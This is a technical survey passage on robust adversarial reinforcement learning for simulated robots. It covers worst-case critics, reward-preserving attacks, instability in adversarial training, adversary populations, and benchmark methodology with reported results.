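$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[ \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a' + \delta) \Big]$$

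Gradient descent on the critic approximates the minimum. The algorithm then updates the policy using a weighted average of this critic and an ordinary one, giving the ordinary critic a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. When the two critics' updates to the policy conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each.

The next table shows returns with no disturbance, then returns under the strongest attack tested. In the table, ordinary training uses the TD3 algorithm, and the worst-case critic is added to TD3. The middle column shows the better score of Tessler and colleagues' two versions.

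| Task | Ordinary training | Trained action adversary | Worst-case critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The trained adversary lowered undisturbed performance on every task, and on Ant and HalfCheetah it ruined the policy. Tessler and colleagues, however, had reported that action-robust training improved performance even without disturbances. The result may depend heavily on tuning, and in this comparison a competing group ran the older method. The critic's advantage under the strongest attack is large on Ant but within the margin of error on Walker2d and Hopper. The attack also uses a critic of the same design as the one used in training, so other attacks might produce different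 results.

For false observations, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, reuse the runs that ordinary training has already collected. Their method, Advis, first computes guaranteed bounds on what the policy network can output when the observation moves within its budget. From these it builds a pessimistic version of the policy, $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, which gives better-than-average actions the lowest probability the bounds allow and worse-than-average actions the highest. It then weights each recorded run by how much more or less likely the run would have been under the pessimistic policy:

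$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The weighted average of the returns estimates the return under attack, and the policy is then trained to raise this estimate or bring it closer to the normal return.

The ratios multiply, so long runs are difficult to use. Suppose the policy takes a good action with probability 0.8 and the pessimistic version takes it with probability 0.6. One such step gives a weight of 0.75, and two give 0.56. After a hundred such steps the weight is about 3 in ten trillion, so the run contributes almost nothing to the estimate. Advis therefore works with short stretches of each run, uses estimators with lower variance and raises the attack budget gradually during training.

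Andam and colleagues tested every policy against 2,328 trained attackers. Advis had the best worst-case return on all three tasks, with 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d. Zhang and colleagues' alternating method, without the smoothness penalty they sometimes added, scored 343, 869 and 222. With batches of similar size, training on HalfCheetah took 1.67 hours for Advis and 2.53 for the alternating method. However, the robustness of Advis came with lower returns in normal conditions. On Walker2d without an attack, it scored 4,627, compared with 6,132 for the alternating method.

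The same group's *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines methods that add a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}$$

Andam and colleagues proved that three such penalties each appear in an upper bound on the gap between a policy's normal return and its return under the worst observation attack. Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty appears in all the bounds, which helps explain why adding it to the other penalties works so well. WocaR-RL, one of those other penalties, steers the policy towards actions with a good estimated worst case. Adding the smoothness penalty to it raised the worst return on HalfCheetah from −89 to 4,397.

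They also replaced the fixed weight $\lambda$ with one that adjusts automatically. The designer sets a tolerated loss, say 20% of the normal return, and the weight rises when the estimated gap exceeds that tolerance and falls otherwise. Under the same testing procedure, the best versions reached worst-case returns of 4,802 on HalfCheetah and 4,644 on Walker2d, both well above Advis, and 1,487 on Hopper, slightly below Advis.

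The stated tolerance guides training but doesn't guarantee the result. The score of the Hopper policy trained with a 20% tolerance fell from 2,617 to 1,487 under the strongest attack, a loss of 43%. A stricter tolerance didn't reliably help. On HalfCheetah, one version scored 888 under attack with a tolerance of 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%.

### Setting the disturbance budget

An adversary with too small a budget barely changes what the policy learns, while one with too large a budget can prevent it from learning at all. When Zhai and colleagues raised RARL's force limit from 1.3 to 5.8, performance on both pendulum tasks dropped sharply beyond a certain point, because the adversary could knock the pole over whatever the protagonist did. Performance on HalfCheetah, which is hard to destabilise, hardly changed. Results on Hopper went up and down, possibly because a forward push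 is much more dangerous than a backward one to a robot that hops forward. A force limit that works for one machine is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for another.

Matching the training budget to the expected disturbance is a reasonable start. Nie and colleagues tested Walker2d policies against action disturbances of 0.2 and got the best results from training budgets between 0.20 and 0.25. The lower end of that range suited weak, random disturbances, and the higher end suited deliberate attacks. But a single budget sets the same limit in every state, even though a disturbance that is trivial in one state can be fatal in another.

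Schott and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow bridge. On open ground, an adversary can push the agent around or hide most of what it sees, and the agent can recover. On the bridge, the same interference makes crossing practically impossible, even with unlimited training. If there is another route that costs only a little more, attacks near the bridge teach the agent to take it. If the bridge is the only way across, strong attacks there teach it nothing useful, and it may learn to stay away from the goal. In their grid world, standard robust planning with a large budget produced exactly this timid behaviour. (Changing the adversary's goal, for instance by rewarding it for regret, is another way to discourage unsolvable tasks.)

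Their remedy is the reward-preserving attack. For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $Q_{\text{normal}}$ be the best achievable return with no attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable return against the strongest attack in the full budget. An attack $\xi$ preserves a fraction $\alpha$ of the reward if some policy adapted to that attack can still achieve

$$Q_\xi(s, a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s, a) + \alpha \big( Q_{\text{normal}}(s, a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s, a) \big)$$

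Suppose the normal value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and $\alpha = 0.6$. The gap is 80, and 60% of it is 48, so a well-adapted policy must still be able to achieve at least 20 + 48 = 68 under attack. On open ground, a push of 5 newtons might leave 90 achievable, which is allowed. On the bridge, the same push might leave only 30, so the adversary has to push more gently there. The limit doesn't apply to the current protagonist's score, which may be far below 68 while it is still learning.

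The value of $\alpha$ also affects how much normal performance the policy will give up for safety. For example, the bridge might have a normal value of 100 and a worst-case value of 20, while a detour has values of 90 and 40. If $\alpha = 0.6$ and attacks push each route down to its permitted minimum, the bridge is worth 68 and the detour $40 + 0.6 \times 50 = 70$, so the policy takes the detour. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the bridge is worth 84 and the detour 80, so the policy crosses the bridge. In general, the policy gives up a point of normal performance only if it gains more than $\alpha / (1 - \alpha)$ points in the worst case, which is 1.5 when $\alpha = 0.6$.

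Someone still has to choose the full budget, because it determines $Q_{\text{worst}}$. If the budget is so large that the worst case is equally bad everywhere, the rule shrinks all values in proportion, which leaves the ranking of routes unchanged. The policy may then learn to recover from disturbances, but it has no reason to choose a safer route.

Schott and colleagues can't compute the optimal values with neural networks, so they estimate them using a slowly updated copy of the protagonist. A critic predicts the return for different attack strengths, and the algorithm looks for the strongest of 40 candidates that satisfies the rule. It draws the actual strength at random, mostly from below that limit, but occasionally allows a much stronger attack.

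They tested this on HalfCheetah by taking a policy that could already run and training it further under false observations. Values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Policies trained at one fixed attack strength did well mainly at that strength. Policies trained at random strengths did well over a wider range, but in the main comparison the policy with $\alpha = 0.6$ scored higher both with and without attacks. In tests with other attacks, some of the specialised policies did slightly better at the strengths they had trained for.

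This is narrow evidence for a method motivated by bridges. The experiment covers one robot and three random seeds, and Schott and colleagues left attacks on the physics to future work. HalfCheetah is also an easy test, since stronger forces had little effect on it in Zhai and colleagues' experiment. A pendulum or a one-legged hopper can fall at any moment, so either would better test whether adjusting the attack to the state prevents the collapse that fixed budgets cause.

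### Limiting the adversary by stability

Zhai and colleagues' own method restrains the adversary according to whether the system remains stable. It borrows the dissipation inequality from H-infinity control, which works like an energy account. A function $F(s)$ represents the energy stored in the system, and on average over the states the policy visits, it must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')] - F(s) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \left( g^2 \lVert b \rVert - \lVert r \rVert \right)$$

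where $b$ is the disturbance and $g$ limits the gain, as in the control problem described earlier. Stored energy may rise only by as much as the disturbance supplies, less what comes out as the measured signal. A neural network estimates $F$, and both players pay a penalty in training when they violate the inequality. The penalty discourages the adversary from learning pushes that destabilise the system and encourages the protagonist to restore stability.

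The control theory doesn't fully apply here. In H-infinity control, the measured signal is an error that the controller should keep small, but Zhai and colleagues use the reward, which the protagonist tries to maximize. With no disturbance, the inequality would require $F$ to keep falling as long as the robot earns reward, but $F$ can't fall below zero. They also train the network that represents $F$ to match the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average and is often negative. The constraint is therefore better understood as a useful penalty than as a proof of stability.

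The constraint worked well as a penalty in their experiments. Of the 100 mass combinations tested, the constrained policies handled 77 on the pendulum, 44 on the double pendulum, 87 on HalfCheetah and 38 on Hopper, more than RARL on every task. They also tolerated stronger adversaries on the two pendulums, where RARL had collapsed. A controller trained this way in simulation flew a real quadcopter through two racing gates with loads of up to 99 grams. It tracked pitch and roll more accurately than a conventional controller, but yaw less accurately.

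A stability limit makes sense when the main danger is falling over, and it protects training on the machines for which a fixed force limit is hardest to set. It is less useful against failures in which the robot stays upright. Zhang and colleagues' attack made HalfCheetah run steadily in the wrong direction, which a stability limit might allow. Schott and colleagues' rule would restrict an attack that left the robot able to achieve only such low returns, but it measures damage by the task reward, so it can't protect anything the reward leaves out.

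## Why the training can become unstable or overfit to one adversary

Training can fail even with a well-chosen disturbance budget. Alternating updates can lead to states where neither player learns anything useful, or can produce a protagonist that withstands the adversary it trained with but fails against a different one. Control theorists have analysed the instability in systems simple enough for exact proofs, while the evidence on overfitting comes mostly from simulated robots.

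### Instability in a one-dimensional system

*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) studies RARL on linear systems with quadratic costs. In such a system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control and the disturbance. The adversary is penalized for the force it uses, as in H-infinity control.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. The state is $x$, the control is $u$ and the adversary's push is $w$:

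$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$$

The protagonist sets $u = -kx$, where $k$ is a fixed gain. Each step adds $x^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2$, with $\gamma = 2$, to a total that the protagonist tries to minimize and the adversary tries to maximize.

With $k = 0.5$ and no adversary, the state halves at every step, so the controller is stable. If the adversary pushes with a constant force $w$, the state settles at $2w$, because half of $2w$ plus another $w$ is $2w$ again. At each step, the protagonist's penalty is then $4w^2$ for the state plus $w^2$ for the control, while the adversary's penalty is only $4w^2$. The adversary gains $w^2$ per step for as long as the run lasts, and pushing harder increases the gain, so its best response is unbounded.

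Whether this happens depends on the worst-case amplification of a disturbance, as in H-infinity control, here measured on the state and control together. For gains between 0 and 1, it equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{1 + k^2}}{k}$$

At $k = 0.5$ this is $\sqrt{1.25}/0.5$, or about 2.24, which exceeds $\gamma$. At $k = 1$ it is about 1.41, and the problem is well posed. The controller then removes the whole state at each step, so a push of $w$ adds $2w^2$ to the protagonist's penalty on the next step and $4w^2$ to the adversary's, and the adversary does best by not pushing.

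Gradient training runs straight into the problem at $k = 0.5$. Let the adversary use a linear policy, $w = \ell x$, starting from $\ell = 0$. From an initial state of 1, the total cost is

$$\frac{1.25 - 4\ell^2}{1 - (0.5 + \ell)^2}$$

This rises from 1.67 at $\ell = 0$ to 3.21 at $\ell = 0.4$ and about 14.6 at $\ell = 0.49$, and it grows without bound as $\ell$ approaches 0.5, where the state stops shrinking. Every update raises $\ell$, and a step past 0.5 makes the state grow indefinitely. Zhang, Hu and Başar found the same behaviour in their own one-dimensional system, even with exact gradients and a step size of $10^{-10}$.

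A better starting gain doesn't help if the players take turns training to completion. At $k = 1.21$ the amplification is about 1.99, just under the limit (for gains between 1 and 2, the denominator is $2 - k$). The adversary's best response is roughly $w = -0.61x$. Once that policy is frozen, the protagonist can switch to $u = 0.61x$, which cancels the adversary's force and leaves the state unchanged. The adversary's force penalty keeps accumulating and counts in the protagonist's favour, so the protagonist's total cost falls towards minus infinity. The protagonist stops controlling the system because its objective now rewards it for making the adversary use force to no effect.

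### A schedule that provably converges

Zhang, Hu and Başar propose a double loop as a remedy. After each small step by the protagonist, the adversary retrains until it reaches its best response to the new policy. They proved that if the starting controller's amplification is below the limit and the steps are small enough, every later controller also stays below the limit and the sequence converges to the Nash equilibrium. In the example above, every gain between 0 and 2 is stable without an adversary, but only gains between about 0.58 and 1.21 are safe starting points. The equilibrium is at about 0.76.

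This guarantee requires a lot of computation. After $N$ outer steps, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to $1/N$, so ten times the accuracy can take ten times as many steps, and each step includes a full training run for the adversary. The designer also needs a safe starting controller. Zhang, Hu and Başar find one by taking any stable controller and lowering its amplification by gradient steps until it passes the test, which requires a way to measure amplification. In their simulations, schedules that need less computation often converged when started from a controller prepared this way, including one that updates both players simultaneously. They have no proof for those schedules, and some that gave the adversary several steps per round still failed from a safe start.

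The proof assumes linear dynamics, quadratic costs, a controller that observes the full state, and no randomness except in the starting state. It also needs standard conditions under which the game has an equilibrium in linear policies. In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2020), one reviewer noted that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice and asked whether classical robust control would suffice when the engineer knows the system's equations. Another had almost never seen controllers of this kind used in practice. A third criticised the slow guaranteed rate, since the faster variant needs a model of the system. The fourth found the assumptions poorly explained and the need for a safe start unproved. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, two of the four doubted the paper's novelty, but the conference accepted it for exposing RARL's instabilities and fixing them in the linear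 case.

Later work relaxed the need for a known model. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL*, proved that a nested algorithm reaches the linear-quadratic equilibrium from experience alone, also at a slow rate. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) estimates the unknown dynamics during the game and bounds the performance lost while learning, assuming the inputs vary enough to reveal how the system responds. *Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (2026) analyzes convergence for a continuous-time version with random noise. All three still assume linear dynamics.

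The results don't apply directly to RARL's simulated robots. Pinto and colleagues' adversary has a hard force limit and no penalty for using force, and runs have a maximum length, so neither player's total reward can become infinite. Instead, the robot spends much of its training on the floor. Wu and colleagues plotted the states that a simulated walker visited during RARL training and found many with a low, tilted torso and almost no forward speed. Making the adversary attack harder in such states made training markedly less stable, while making it attack less strongly raised returns.

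### Why one adversary may not be enough

Training can also stabilize and still produce a fragile policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there. The adversary then does better by blowing from the south, and the robot then does better by leaning south, and so on.

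This game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of deterministic policies, at least one player can gain by changing its policy. When training stops, the robot is leaning against the wind it faced most recently, so it may fall if the wind comes from the other side or if there is no wind.

Adding noise to the adversary's actions doesn't solve this. Policies for continuous actions usually draw each action from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. If the noise is small, the wind still comes from a predictable side, and if it is large, the gusts mostly cancel out. A hundred gusts of strength 1 from random sides typically add up to a net push of about 10, compared with 100 if they all come from the same side. The robot needs practice against a strong wind that keeps blowing from one side, without knowing in advance which side. The adversary would therefore have to pick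 a side at random at the start of each run and stick to it, which amounts to randomising over whole policies.

Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), the method that Vinitsky and colleagues propose, approximates this by training $n$ adversaries, $\nu_1$ to $\nu_n$, with one drawn at random for each run:

$$\max_\mu \min_{\nu_1, \dots, \nu_n} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\mu, \nu_i)$$

Each adversary receives the negative of the protagonist's reward, learns only from its own runs, and gets no reward for differing from the others. Against a fixed protagonist, they could all do equally well by using the same most damaging attack, and the population would then be no harder to face than one adversary. They differ because they start from different random weights and learn from different runs. If the protagonist adapts too closely to one adversary, the others can exploit the resulting weakness.

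To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Protagonists trained with one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, while those trained with three did well against all of them. This may simply be because the adversaries in the groups of three were weaker, so the tests with changed physics matter more. The table gives average rewards over ten seeds. In the "uneven friction" tests, some parts of the robot's body had high friction and the rest had low friction.

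| Task and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, uneven friction | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, uneven friction | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
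| Ant, uneven friction | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a single adversary nearly doubled the score in one Hopper test but made little difference in most of the others. Training against a population of adversaries did much better than training against one on Hopper, somewhat better on HalfCheetah, and barely better on Ant. Pinto and colleagues had reported more consistent gains from a single adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that this is because Pinto's adversary pushed on carefully chosen parts of the body, while their own added its actions to the protagonist's commands. That would fit Zhai and colleagues' finding that forces on the body prepared policies for changed masses better than interference with actions did.

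Domain randomisation outperformed the adversary populations on Hopper and Ant. It had an advantage in the mass-and-friction tests because it trained on exactly those ranges. But it did worse on HalfCheetah than training with no disturbance, because the policy specialised in low friction at the expense of everything else. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, randomisation became the most robust method on HalfCheetah too.

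The population added no running time, because the hardware could process all the adversaries together. But the total amount of simulation stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger population had less experience to learn from. Hopper's scores in the uneven-friction tests rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then generally declined. Vinitsky and colleagues also left open whether a population is necessary. They did not test a single adversary that receives a random number at the start of each run, which could in principle learn to blow from the north for some numbers and from the south for others.

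A protagonist can also overfit because its adversary stops improving. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training humanoid robots, argues that training an adversary on the negated reward doesn't guarantee that it keeps getting stronger, and that a policy trained against a weak adversary becomes robust only to weak attacks.

### Training on the worst few

Averaging over a whole population has the drawback that weak adversaries count as much as dangerous ones. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, keep ten adversaries but train on only the three that currently do the most damage. In each round, the algorithm runs the protagonist against all ten and updates the three against which the protagonist earns the lowest return. It then ranks all ten again and updates the protagonist on its average return against the new lowest three.

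Dong and colleagues tested the finished policies against newly trained adversaries. The returns below are on a normalised scale.

| Task | No adversary | One (RARL) | Population (RAP) | Worst three of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The gains are large, although the herd's scores have standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.23. Dong and colleagues trained these policies with TRPO, the algorithm Pinto and colleagues used. With PPO, a related algorithm, a single adversary did as well as the herd on Hopper (0.88 against 0.87), but the herd kept its lead on the other two tasks. Updating all ten adversaries instead of the worst three lowered the Hopper score under TRPO from 0.84 to 0.63, which suggests that performance depends on which adversaries are updated as well as how many there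 are.

The theory behind the method does not show that a small set of adversaries is enough. Dong and colleagues proved that a sufficiently varied set of fixed adversaries contains, for every protagonist, one that does nearly as much damage as the worst possible adversary. They conclude that the number needed is modest, roughly the range of possible returns divided by the permitted error, but their theorem gives this only as a lower bound. The actual number could be far larger, because adversaries can differ from one another in many independent ways.

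A second theorem covers adversaries drawn at random. If one random adversary in a hundred were close enough to the worst, 299 draws would include at least one of them with 95% probability. For neural networks with tens of thousands of weights, the fraction is probably much smaller. Neither theorem applies to the tested algorithm, because its adversaries learn.

Dong and colleagues also present averaging over the worst three of the ten adversaries as a way to reduce excessive caution. This works only while the adversaries differ. If all ten were trained perfectly, they could all adopt the same worst attack, and the average over the worst three would equal the worst case. Any extra realism therefore depends on the adversaries remaining imperfect. The method also needs more simulation than RARL because it runs all ten adversaries twice in every round to rank them.

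### Searching for a mixed equilibrium

If a game has no pure equilibrium, it makes sense to look for a mixed one directly. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, replace each player's single network with a probability distribution over networks. To sample from that distribution, they add random noise to every gradient step. For the protagonist's weights $\theta$, the update is

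$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta R + \sqrt{2\eta}\, \epsilon\, \xi$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution and $\epsilon$ sets the amount of noise. The adversary's update has a minus sign before the gradient.

They illustrate the benefit with a toy game in which the protagonist picks $\theta$ to maximise $\theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$ and the adversary picks $\omega$ to minimise it. The equilibrium is at $\theta = \omega = 0$, with a value of 0, but both players' gradients are also zero wherever $\theta\omega = 0.5$. At $\theta = 0.5$ and $\omega = 1$, for example, the value is −0.25. The protagonist could raise it to 0 by moving $\theta$ to 0 or 1, but this point is a minimum with respect to $\theta$, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction to move.

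Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient training gets stuck on this curve if it starts with $\theta\omega$ above 0.5, whereas the noisy version moves closer to the equilibrium on average. The proofs cover only two toy polynomials and offer no guarantee for neural networks. The algorithm also returns one network per player, so the deployed policy is not a mixture. Kamalaruban and colleagues claim only a more stable way of training and do not argue that mixed equilibria are better solutions.

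On simulated robots with changed masses and friction, their method scored higher overall than ordinary gradient training. It also worked on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' algorithm had failed. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they tried 24 combinations of noise settings for it and six for each competitor, then kept the best for each task. The method takes up to 15 gradient steps for each step of ordinary training, though a version with a single noisy step gave competitive results.

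### Limiting the adversary's rationality

Another option is to start with an adversary that often makes mistakes. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, let the adversary choose push $b$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\nu(b \mid s) \propto \exp\left(-Q(s, b)/\alpha\right)$$

where $Q(s, b)$ is the protagonist's expected return after that push and $\alpha$ is called the temperature. Suppose one push would leave the protagonist with a return of 4 and another with 5. At a temperature of 10, the adversary picks the more damaging push 52% of the time, which is almost random. At 1 it does so 73% of the time, and at 0.1 almost always. When both players choose in this way, the outcome is a quantal response equilibrium, which approaches a Nash equilibrium as the temperatures fall to zero.

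The QARL algorithm starts the adversary at a high temperature and lowers it as the protagonist improves. It draws temperatures from a distribution and shifts that distribution towards zero only as far as it can while keeping the protagonist's estimated return above a threshold. The designer sets the threshold for each task, for example 5 for a hopping robot and 2,000 for a four-legged robot in a maze. In the maze, an adversary blew wind across part of the route. RARL's policy never learned to get through, while QARL's learned to anchor one leg and push forward with the others. QARL's policy could withstand wind four times as strong as in training.

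Across 15 simulated tasks, QARL raised scores under changed physical conditions by 49% compared with training without an adversary, while RARL raised them by 10% and Kamalaruban and colleagues' method by 20%. A similar curriculum that gradually raised the adversary's maximum force, instead of its rationality, lowered scores by 3%. QARL's advantage over Kamalaruban and colleagues' method may come partly from the type of disturbance, because their adversary interfered with the protagonist's commands while QARL's applied forces to the body.

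Wu and colleagues, whose RACER builds on QARL, found little difference between QARL and RARL in their tests against newly trained adversaries. QARL scored 4 points lower than RARL on Walker-Run and 25 points higher on Cheetah-Run, with standard deviations of around 50. Kamalaruban and colleagues' method averaged lower than RARL on all four tasks and scored less than half as much on Cartpole-Balance. These results don't contradict QARL's large advantage in 2023, which came from tests with changed physics and no adversary, but they give little reason to think that QARL makes a policy harder for a new adversary to exploit.

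QARL needs no extra adversary networks, but it must collect runs at several temperatures and estimate returns before each change to the distribution. Reddi and colleagues proved that the optimal policies at given temperatures form a quantal response equilibrium, but did not prove that training finds them. The curriculum also ends with a single, nearly rational adversary, as in RARL, so in a game like the one with the wind, training still has no pure equilibrium to reach.

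### Convergence results from 2025 and 2026

Even a simple game shows why convergence is difficult. The protagonist chooses $\theta$ to raise the product $\theta\omega$, and the adversary chooses $\omega$ to lower it. The equilibrium is $\theta = \omega = 0$. If both players follow their gradients continuously, they circle the equilibrium forever, and with fixed-size steps they spiral outwards. Their average position over a full circle is the equilibrium, though they never reach it. Many guarantees for games apply to such averages, whereas RARL keeps the protagonist's final policy. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies the convergence of the final policies for players who learn only from the rewards of the actions they took.

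Researchers have recently analysed an idealised version of the noisy updates that Kamalaruban and colleagues used, with infinitely many copies of each player, by tracking how the distribution of the copies' weights changes. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) proves that this system converges exponentially fast to a mixed equilibrium if the players follow a running average of past gradients and receive a fixed bonus for randomness. If the bonus shrinks slowly enough, the system reaches an equilibrium of the original game.

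Without the averaging, the known guarantee is weaker. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (2026) shows that the standard updates converge when they start close to the equilibrium. They need not converge from every starting point, since *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow* (2026) studies solutions that keep oscillating. Adding noise to the gradients therefore does not rule out cycling by itself.

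*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves convergence for a game between a self-driving car and an adversary that generates the movements of other traffic. A penalty keeps the adversary's choices close to a reference distribution, and under idealised updates each round shrinks the players' distance from equilibrium by at least a fixed proportion. The penalty stabilises the game but also changes it, so the car ends up with the best policy against an adversary that stays fairly close to the reference traffic. Such an adversary may be more realistic than the worst case, but the resulting policy has no guarantee against the worst case.

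## How robustness is tested, and what the tests show

A protagonist's score during adversarial training is a poor measure of its robustness because the score depends on how strong both players are. A high score may only mean that the adversary was weak.

In the benchmark suite *RRLS*, a HalfCheetah protagonist trained with Tessler and colleagues' blended actions earned 10,990 against its own adversary, while a RARL protagonist earned −74 against its own. Under changed friction and masses, however, RARL had the better worst-case score on HalfCheetah and on the other four tasks, although the blended-action policies had scored higher in training on three of those four. The training scores were not comparable because the two adversaries could do different things.

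Dividing a policy's score under attack by its undisturbed score can give a misleading measure of robustness. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) used a ratio of this kind, averaged over several attack strengths, where 1 means no loss. One of its lunar-lander policies scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under three kinds of false observation because it was a bad policy to begin with, and small errors in its observations sometimes pushed it into better actions. Its best training reward was 122.5, while policies from two other algorithms reached 273 and 286. A driving policy in the same study scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, both without a defence and with each defence tested. That policy may be robust, but one that does the same thing whatever it observes would get the same score.

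### What a sound test requires

Designers should freeze the protagonist before testing it. They should also divide the disturbances into three groups: one for training, one for choosing settings such as the force limit, and one held back for the final test. If they choose settings using the same disturbances they report results on, those results will partly reflect luck.

In one test, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained several humanoid policies with floor friction between 0.2 and 1.1, body-part masses up to 1.3 times normal and command delays up to 60 milliseconds. It then tested them at a friction of 0.1, 1.5 times normal mass and a delay of 80 milliseconds. This checks whether a policy can handle conditions beyond its training range, but not whether it can handle a new kind of disturbance.

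Results also vary with the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the noise in training. The designers have to train again from scratch with new seeds to average out this variation, because more test runs of one finished policy don't reduce it. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 50 points, and one method is on average 50 points better than another, a study would need about 17 seeds per method to detect the difference four times out of five. *RRLS* used ten, while Chen and colleagues used five for most tasks and three for the humanoid.

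Worst-case scores also tend to be too low. *RRLS* divides the range of each physical constant into evenly spaced values, runs the policy at every combination and takes the lowest average as the worst-case score. That average can be low because of unlucky runs as well as hard conditions. Running the policy again at the worst combination, with new episodes, would correct this.

The most demanding part of the test is training new adversaries against the frozen protagonist, preferably several from different starting points. One successful adversary is enough to show a real weakness, but if they all fail, the search may have been too short, so the amount of computation used in the attack matters as much as the score. Andam and colleagues were unusually thorough, training 2,328 attackers.

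### Benchmark rankings

In its main comparison, *RRLS* changes three physical constants per robot and holds them fixed during each run. For Hopper, these are floor friction, torso mass and thigh mass. The table gives averages over five tasks, on a scale where ordinary training scores 0 and Tanabe and colleagues' max-min method scores 1.

| Training | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
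| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Blended actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Max-min method | 1 | 1 |

RARL had a better worst-case score than ordinary training on all five tasks, but a lower average score on three of them. Randomisation had a better worst-case score than RARL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but a worse one on Ant and on a humanoid that has to stand up. (The paper's text reverses these results, but its table is clear.) Randomisation had the advantage of training on exactly the ranges used in the test. The humanoid results are too noisy to rank the methods, because the max-min method's score of 1 there has a standard deviation of 3.3.

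*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, with over 60 tasks and disturbances to observations, rewards, actions and the environment. One of its adversaries is a language model that receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the policy to act on. On Ant, it lowered an ordinary policy's score more than uniform random noise did. The main comparisons don't include RARL or domain randomisation. The comparisons of robust methods also apply the disturbances during both training and testing, so they measure how well an algorithm learns under disturbance, not how well its policy handles disturbances that were absent from training. Some tests of ordinary algorithms introduced the disturbances only after training, and scores then fell especially quickly. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial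 Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, both suites are still new and not widely used.

*RobustRLlib*, published in October 2026, compares 17 robust methods with six ordinary ones under 273 disturbances. Most of the comparison uses policies frozen after training, with scores scaled so that 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a good one. Robust methods averaged 10.3 points more than ordinary ones under the mildest disturbances, such as a 10% change in gravity, but only 5.1 points more under the strongest, such as a 40% change. Both groups scored lower as the disturbances grew.

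Part of that lead comes from the underlying learning algorithms. When Chen and colleagues compared each method with the algorithm it was built on, methods that disturb the physical environment during training gained an average of 6.6 points (95% interval 3.8 to 9.6). This average combines RARL with domain randomisation, so it can't be used to separate their effects.

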